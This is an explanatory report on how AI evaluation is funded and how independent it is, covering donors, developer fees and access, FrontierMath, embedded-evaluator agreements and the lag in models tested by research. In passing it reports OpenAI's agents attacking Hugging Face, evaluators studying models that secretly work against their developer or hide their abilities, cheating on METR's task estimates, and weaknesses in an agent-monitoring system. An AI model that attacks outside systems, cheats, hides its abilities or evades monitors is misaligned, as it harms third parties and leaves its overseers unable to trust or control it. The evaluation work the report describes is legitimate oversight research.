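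Some people who worry about human extinction don't think evaluation deserves the money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations start by assuming companies may continue developing AI, which leaves the public to prove that a system is dangerous. A funder who accepted this argument might pay for campaigns to restrict AI instead. Whether a funder supports evaluation therefore depends partly on how they think society should handle the risk.

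Coefficient has a good reply to the charge that it distorts the field, because for years the field barely existed. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the risks seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run programme that became MATS, a training scheme for safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and groups now have around 100. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

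Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks also produced tests that the British and American government institutes used, several of them to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Without that call, the institutes might have had fewer good tests. If the money would otherwise have gone to another cause, such as farm animal welfare, spending it on catastrophic risk took no grants away from tests of hiring software.

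This reply is more convincing about money than about people, because a capable researcher can only work on so many tests and will probably choose subjects that somebody will fund. A field-building grant can therefore increase the total amount of evaluation while drawing some researchers away from other questions. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

Who founded a field also matters less once the field has grown. In its letter, Coefficient warns its staff against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. Small funders can support people whom a large one has missed. According to *Regranting in 2026*, four people using Manifund's money gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient, more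 than Coefficient had given to all technical AI safety work in 2025. This example shows that a second opinion can be valuable, though Manifund's supporters naturally emphasize their best result.

METR has reduced its dependence on any one donor. Its long list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation but not Coefficient, and METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch depends much more on one donor. Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or about 96%, of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch gives amounts. Epoch also earns money from contracts, but its other listed donations total less than a tenth of Coefficient's October 2026 grant.

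## What happens when developers supply the money or the access?

An evaluation group that can't get a grant may turn to the company whose model it wants to test. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, free model use or both, although some decline it. Even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a model that isn't public yet.

### Fees, credits, permission and personal ties

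Fees create the most familiar conflict of interest. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. OpenAI also rules out payment that depends on results.

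These rules remove the direct reward for a good result, but the evaluator may still want the developer to hire it again. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $300,000 a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60% (the numbers are invented). Publishing the report would cost the evaluator an expected $90,000 in the next year alone. A firm with twenty similar clients could easily absorb that loss, but an evaluator that specialises in frontier models can't have that many, because only a handful of companies build them.

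API credits, which let evaluators use a developer's models free or at a discount through its programming interface, are easier to overlook. METR refuses developers' money but uses their free model access for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing nonprofit AVERI in January 2026. AVERI also refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts credits from six of them, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

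Credits from a developer can be worth a lot to a small group. Running nine models once through the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would use 13% of a $300,000 grant. If the developer stopped providing credits, the group might have to drop its next study. A richer evaluator could pay the normal price, as long as the developer sold access to the model.

Permission to publish is harder to replace. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing, and classed the outputs of unreleased models and anything a tester discovered by using them as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester who found a flaw in an unreleased version therefore needed OpenAI's consent to describe it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have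 all published reports after such a review.

Developers also decide what evaluators can test before a release, which limits even government-funded evaluators. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but the institute couldn't verify this.

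Career and social ties are the hardest to write rules about. Developers and evaluators hire from the same small group of people, so an evaluator may be judging former colleagues or a possible future employer. Apollo's policy covers financial interests, but it would be difficult to exclude everyone with a friend at OpenAI. These ties can also be useful, because someone who has worked at a developer knows better what to ask for.

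### What happened with FrontierMath?

In 2024 Epoch AI set out to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50.

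Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to name it. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it presented its o3 model on December 20. In that demonstration, o3 scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch then disclosed the partnership but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

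In January 2025, an Epoch contractor objected publicly in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. It argues that most contractors had expected that the questions would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That explains why Epoch didn't tell the public, but not why many of the mathematicians were unaware too, since Epoch says the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying.

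OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't check either statement. A developer that has the answers can, even without training on them, test several versions of a model and report the best score.

The holdout set was meant to help with this, but Epoch was still finalising it in January 2025, so it couldn't have confirmed the December result. It also had only 50 problems. A score of 25% on a set that size has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so Epoch could use it to detect that a model had memorised many answers but could easily miss a modest advantage.

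None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself and published a score of about 10%, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025). That was far below the score OpenAI, Epoch's funder, had presented, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3, possibly with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems.

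Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI still owned the problems. Epoch could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Rival developers couldn't see this material, which gave OpenAI an advantage. Other funding for the benchmark was scarce. Epoch lists a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

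### What do the embedded-evaluator agreements allow?

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their key findings without the companies' editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access." Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but didn't specify how it should work.

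*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on October 5 both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publications. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

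Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI signed with four evaluators on November 16. The terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and, for OpenAI, mostly from documents quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
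| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
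| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings during training | Some findings public, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR takes no payment for this evaluation work, Apollo generally charges for its work, and OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. Anthropic's use of Faculty, a commercial firm owned by Accenture, seems inconsistent with that condition unless service fees don't count as funding.

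METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the six. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, but Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors.

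OpenAI's terms are narrower, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things assessors may see. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

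Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

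Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company can decide much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator with full control over its conclusions could still miss a serious problem if the agreement didn't let it examine the area where the problem lay.

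### Can METR be independent without paying its own way?

METR can afford to refuse developers' fees because its donors give enough money. Developers therefore can't threaten its staff's salaries, but they can deny METR access to their internal models and records.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how relying on a developer for access can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The Indian Express reports that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents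 had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

This is unusually direct evidence that access can influence an evaluator who takes no fee. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, and the influence may have been small. But readers can't measure it, because they can't compare the report with one by people who didn't expect to need OpenAI's cooperation again.

METR has also published criticism of its partners' work. In a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. In October, METR announced in its *Updates* that two researchers had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November.

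So developers don't always punish criticism. But METR is well known, and excluding it would attract attention. A developer might treat a small evaluator differently, and if it quietly stopped inviting that evaluator, the public would probably never hear about it.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Evaluators inside a company rely on its employees to find and explain records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood.

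The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account of his firing. He says OpenAI told him it was over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI really fired him because he repeatedly warned that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

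Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any company secrets. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

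OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the case involved allegations of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

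OpenAI hasn't made its evidence public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Dismissing someone for leaking company secrets can be justified, but if the remaining staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, they are safest telling evaluators less. The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the researchers are one side of the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

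### How much does payment bias findings?

Medicine has the best evidence on sponsorship, because different funders have paid for thousands of studies of similar treatments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies by funder. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies had favourable effectiveness results, for example, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

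The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard measures of quality, so a reader relying on them would have missed the problem. Companies might choose weaker rival treatments for comparison or leave disappointing results unpublished. They might also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce the same gap without any bias.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) largely avoids this last problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. A drug appeared about 0.15 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. That is below the conventional threshold for a small effect (0.2), but it could easily change which of two similar drugs looks better.

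Credit ratings resemble paid AI evaluation more closely, since the company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) from the period when this arrangement began. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came from bonds with higher expected fees or lower quality, for which the conflict of interest was greatest.

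*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which bundle debts together and sell slices with different levels of risk. Many of these investments collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. One leading agency often gave its top rating, AAA, to a larger slice than its own model supported, and deals that exceeded the model's result by more were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next rating down. The study had no comparison group of ratings paid for by investors, so it can't show how much fees contributed to the generous ratings.

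No comparable study of paid and unpaid AI evaluators appears to exist, and there may be too few evaluations to conduct one. Detecting a rise in favourable results from 50% to 64%, with the usual 80% power, would take roughly 200 paid and 200 unpaid evaluations. The system cards examined in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* cited only about 166 outside evaluations. A bias as large as medicine's could therefore go undetected in those records.

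The comparison with these fields is useful mainly because AI evaluators also make many judgement calls. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could choose a method that favoured the developer without inventing any data. A commercial evaluator could also get much of its income from a few large clients, as with the rating agencies.

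Bias may be weaker in AI evaluation for several reasons. Anyone can retest a public model, while repeating a drug trial takes patients and years of work. Drug companies often need favourable trials before they can sell a product, but AI developers can mostly release a model whatever an outside evaluator finds. The pressure on developers to get favourable results could grow as laws begin to require audits. Many evaluators also entered the field because they worry about AI, and their donors often share that worry, so they might be inclined to exaggerate risks instead. On the other hand, an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, while a rating agency can often judge a company from its public accounts.

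Payment from developers seems likely to make some findings more favourable, but the size of the effect in AI is unknown, so it would be a mistake to apply the 1.27 ratio directly to AI evaluations.

### What can only developers provide?

OpenAI defends these arrangements mainly by arguing that good evaluation needs expertise, stable funding and access to sensitive material. For GPT-5, it gave outside testers early versions of the model, including some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning. Those organisations could then look for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, which might not have appeared in its final answers.

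Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skills for such an experiment, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It then published which of their recommended changes it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review was less independent than a separate test, but it probably improved the experiment.

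FrontierMath partly supports the same defence. Epoch had looked for other funders, and OpenAI's money helped produce a difficult benchmark that Epoch could use to test every company's models. The secrecy and exclusive access caused the harm, and OpenAI could have paid for the problems without either.

The case for developers providing access is much stronger than the case for them paying fees, because METR gets access without charging them. But most evaluators don't have donors like METR's. For a small group, the realistic alternative to an evaluation the developer pays for may be no evaluation, and a paid one can still be valuable if the group controls its methods and can publish unfavorable results.

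## Why do published studies so often test old models?

High prices, slow grants, career pressures and restricted access could all lead researchers to test models that are no longer the best available. Two large studies from 2026 measured this lag in published research and found that it is growing, but the evidence on its causes is much weaker.

### How far behind is the typical study?

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records. They kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as a medical, legal or coding problem, and reported a numerical result. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the records and extract the names of the models each paper tested.

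To compare those models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index relies on item response theory, the method from exam design, so it works even for models that took different tests. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor then calculated

*gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper*

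The median gap between the model a paper tested and the best model available was 10.45 points, across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. About 17% of these papers had no gap because they tested the best model available.

Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, because a point isn't a percentage of tasks or a fixed amount of skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and a new generation of the same kind of model has typically added about 12. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress at the frontier.

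The estimate depends heavily on when each test took place. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse included a test date. For the others, they generally assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. This is about the usual time between submitting a paper and publishing it, so it leaves no time for analysing the results and writing them up. If a test took place earlier than assumed, the best model at the time was probably weaker and the true gap smaller.

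No such assumption was necessary for 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score. Their median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. The estimate for the full set changes a great deal with the assumed delay:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth in the gap per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
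| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

If the typical test took place a year before publication, the full set would have nearly the same gap as the 746 papers. The dating assumption alone could therefore explain most of the difference between 10.45 and 3.52. But the two sets also contain different kinds of papers. For example, 28% of medical papers gave a test date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully, so 3.52 could be too low for everyone else.

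The 180-day assumption probably fits some papers better than others. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv preprints (papers posted before peer review). Preprints don't have to wait for reviewers, so assuming the same delay for both may exaggerate the gap for journal articles and understate it for preprints.

Researchers also don't always specify which model they mean by "ChatGPT", a product that has run many models. When a paper gave no version, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and fairly weak model. Leaving out these papers reduces the median gap to 7.49 points. Assuming instead that they used the best model then available in ChatGPT reduces it to 2.21 points, but that assumption is probably too generous because many users didn't have the best version.

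The gap grew by an estimated 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), about a third of the frontier's own rate of improvement. Researchers were therefore moving to better models, but not quickly enough to keep up. The estimate stayed positive under every dating assumption and on two other scales of model ability, so the evidence that the gap grew is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

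The gap did not grow steadily. Its median was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024, and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. In 2023, researchers most often tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though GPT-4 was available for most of the year. By 2024 they most often tested GPT-4, which was still close to the frontier when many of them ran their tests. The gap then widened as newer models improved on GPT-4. Because of these swings, an average over the whole period is a poor predictor of the next few years.

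### How old are the models in medical research?

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the evaluation lag, which is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. Of these, 5,775 named a model they could date. The mean lag for those records rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the spring of 2026.

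This lag includes the time researchers spend analysing results and waiting for publication. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to exclude that time by comparing models on the test date, so a study can have a gap of zero and still have a long evaluation lag. The reverse can also happen if researchers quickly publish a test of a new but weak model.

Some increase in the lag is automatic. If a developer stops updating a family of models, such as GPT-3.5, that family gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened to the lag if researchers had kept testing the same mix of families as in 2023.

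Suppose half of all papers test model family A, which has no new releases, and half test family B, which has one every quarter. Both start with a lag of one quarter. A year later, A's lag is five quarters and B's is still one. If the mix of papers hasn't changed, the average lag is three quarters. If A's share has fallen to 25%, the average is two. The average has then risen by one quarter instead of two, so the move to newer models has offset half of the increase that would have happened automatically.

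Medical researchers have slowed the growth of the lag by moving to newer model families rather than simply testing the same models. With the 2023 mix of families, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by the spring of 2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the move to newer families offset about 56% of the increase.

Randomised trials had some of the longest lags. The median trial tested a model that was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the median lag was 4.6 quarters longer for trials than for other empirical studies. Using averages instead of medians, they estimated a difference of only 1.6 quarters, which wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

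Only 58 of the 84 trials named a model that Bin Tareaf and colleagues could date. Of those, 36 (62%) tested a family that the team classed as discontinued because its latest release was before 2024. The other 22 tested a family that was still getting updates, and their lag was almost the same as in other studies of such families. The team concludes that trials have long lags mainly because of which models researchers choose, not how long the trials take. If the team is right, researchers could fix much of the problem by choosing newer models.

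### Does model choice really explain the lag in trials?

This conclusion depends on how Bin Tareaf and colleagues date each model. They usually know the family but not the exact version, so they use

*lag = publication quarter − quarter of the family's newest release by that time*

They call this choice cautious because it makes the lag look shorter. But it also hides slow research, the explanation they want to rule out.

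Two hypothetical trials both start in the spring of 2023 and are published in the summer of 2025. One uses the original GPT-4 and the other uses GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models came out in the first quarter of 2023, so each is ten quarters old at publication. But the method counts GPT-4.1, released in the second quarter of 2025, as part of the GPT-4 family, so it gives the GPT-4 trial a lag of one quarter and the GPT-3.5 trial a lag of ten. The whole difference appears to come from model choice, although both trials used equally old models and took equally long.

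The same problem affects the comparison among the 22 trials of updated families, half of which named GPT-4. Updates keep the measured lag short no matter how long a trial takes, so we would expect the lag to differ little between trials and quicker studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials are too few to rule out an effect of slow research. A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem unless researchers also recorded which version each trial used.

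They did test the opposite assumption, that every study used the earliest release of the model family it named. The lag then grew by 0.673 quarters per quarter, about twice the original estimate. This assumption probably goes too far, since it treats a study of GPT-4.1 as a study of the original GPT-4, but the result shows how much the estimate depends on the dating rule. They don't report how trials compare with other studies under this assumption.

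Slow research can also explain why so many trials tested discontinued model families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say a trial takes one to two years from design to publication. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was using a current model, but the family had stopped getting updates by the time the trial was published. Preprint authors could choose their model much later. The gap between the 62% of trials and 16% of preprints that tested discontinued families is therefore consistent with both explanations.

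Some of these trials may not have used an old model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues count "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, as Gringras and Salahshoor do by default. But Gringras and Salahshoor checked 189 papers whose abstracts said only "ChatGPT" and whose full text named an identifiable OpenAI model. That model was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of the papers (63%) and no better in the other 70.

The check covered several fields and wasn't limited to trials, so it doesn't show which models the medical trials used. Misclassification could still change the result a lot. If 30 of the 36 trials had said only "ChatGPT" (the 30 is invented) and the same 63% had used a newer family, about 19 would have been misclassified. The share of trials testing a discontinued family would then fall from 62% to 29%.

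Another problem is that the list of release dates ends in 2025, which exaggerates the lag at the end of the period. A June 2026 paper on DeepSeek gets a lag of five quarters, even though DeepSeek had released V4 in April. The list also classes Kimi, a Chinese model family, as discontinued since 2023, but *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) dates the announcement of Kimi K3 to July 2026. Few medical papers are likely to depend on Kimi, but such errors show that "discontinued" is a rough category.

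The medical data are good evidence that the lag has grown and that many trials name old model families. They don't show that researchers could have avoided most of the lag by choosing differently.

### Price, access, delay, habit and grants

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest several possible causes, including cost, access and publication delay, but they didn't test any of them. Their estimates show why slow publication is hard to separate from outdated choices of model. At publication, the median paper was about 15 points behind the best model available. If researchers ran the tests six months earlier, the paper was already more than 10 points behind at that time, and the delay added less than a third of the gap. If they ran them a year earlier, it was fewer than 4 points behind, and the delay added about three-quarters. Delay could therefore be either a minor cause or the main one, though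 these figures are only a rough guide, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn against using them to divide up the gap for individual papers.

Iacono's smaller audit of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 also suggests that publication delay is part of the reason. The newest model in the median journal article was 395 days old, compared with 56 days in the median preprint. Iacono picked the studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so the figures don't represent the whole literature. Researchers who publish in journals may also work in fields that adopt new models more slowly.

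Studies can be slow to appear even without journal review. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a preprint on data science tasks, tested its models between March and June 2025 but didn't appear until November 2026, at least 16 months later. The models included GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which were new when tested. The researchers also used small, cheap versions of the models, so the results wouldn't have shown what the best model could do even if they had been published immediately.

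Researchers often test a weaker model when a stronger one is available, and slow publication can't explain that choice. Even after excluding every paper that said only "ChatGPT" without specifying the version, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 1,981 of roughly 10,000 papers could have tested a stronger model from the same family. In each case, the stronger model had come out within 90 days of the one tested and was already available on the estimated test date.

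Price is an obvious reason to choose the weaker version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) notes that older models get cheaper after a new release, which gives users a reason to go back to them. Price also influenced Gringras and Salahshoor, who had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. Price is a less convincing explanation for small tests, because a few hundred exam questions cost little to run even on an expensive model, while agent tests can cost thousands of dollars.

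Access may matter more to a doctor or teacher with only a free ChatGPT account. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that academics who can't pay for models will test whatever the free service offers. But limited access can also prevent researchers from testing old models. *Performance stability despite iteration* compared versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on China's medical licensing exam. The researchers couldn't test DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 exam because DeepSeek's website no longer offered the model.

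Habit could explain why GPT-4o was still the most common main model in early 2026, nearly two years after its release. Sticking with a familiar model can be reasonable, because it makes new results easier to compare with old ones and an upgrade can introduce new mistakes. In one test in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution*, which used AI to judge search results, a newer version of Gemini was better overall but misjudged 5.7% of the items that the older version had judged correctly. A team halfway through a study might reasonably decide not to switch.

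Researchers could instead finish the original study and repeat part of it with a newer model, but only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit clearly did so. Academic incentives may be one reason, since a repeat takes time and rarely produces another paper.

The effect of grant cycles is the least certain. A team that plans its budget a year before the work starts may be unable to afford a more expensive model that comes out later. This probably happens sometimes, but Gringras and Salahshoor's data don't link papers to their funders, and many small studies of exam questions probably need no grant. No study has directly tested the effect of habit either. Delay probably explains much of the age of models in journal articles, and price and access probably help explain why researchers choose weaker versions of current ones. How much each contributes is unknown.

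### When is an old result still useful?

A study's results still apply to the model it tested, which people may keep using for years. A hospital that still runs GPT-4o, for example, can learn more from a careful study of GPT-4o than from a quick test of its successor.

Old results can also hold for newer models. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that newer models were only marginally better than earlier ones at choosing relevant papers for a literature review. However, the researchers ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting, so they may have underestimated what those models could do.

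In other cases, changing the model makes a large difference. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated earlier tests of AI in mental health, replacing models that were no longer available. Most scores changed by less than 0.05, even in some tests where a newer model graded the same kind of answers. But replacing the model that wrote the answers changed several measures considerably, so we can't tell from a study's age alone whether its result will hold.

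Iacono suggests judging how long a finding will last by the type of claim it makes. Rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do tend to age quickly. Findings about trust, learning or how people organise their work may last longer, though they can also change if a better model changes what people use it for. Iacono hasn't tested this proposal, but it fits the examples here. *One Run Is Not Enough* mainly concludes that a single run is an unreliable way to judge a model, which is a point about method. It explicitly doesn't claim that newer models are as inconsistent as the ones it tested.

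We also learn much more about newer models from an old model's success than from its failure. If an old model could write working malware, newer models can probably do it too, unless their developers have added safeguards. But newer models may succeed where an old one failed. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 solved 74.9% a little over a year later. The two tests used different setups, so the change of model doesn't explain the whole increase, but a claim that AI can't fix most of these bugs would have gone from true to false in that time.

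### When do claims about "AI" mislead?

A claim misleads when it covers much more than the study tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably decide that no current model is worth trying.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a whole (confidence interval 47% to 58%). The odds of an abstract doing this rose by about 23% a year, which would take a share of 50% to about 55% after one year. The estimate depends on an AI model's reading of the abstracts, which they corrected using a sample of 231 papers that two people also read.

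Not all of these conclusions are misleading, because a paper that tests ten leading models has a much better basis for a general claim than a paper that tests one. Gringras and Salahshoor also found that 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and science had three problems at once: their best model was at least 12 points behind the frontier, they used a basic setup or left out important settings, and they drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. These papers seem the most likely to mislead readers, though some of their conclusions may still be correct.

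Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative and positive conclusions about AI didn't differ significantly in how far the models they tested lagged behind the frontier. This is evidence against the idea that critics of AI systematically test worse models and so make the literature too pessimistic. It doesn't show that the negative results would hold for better models.

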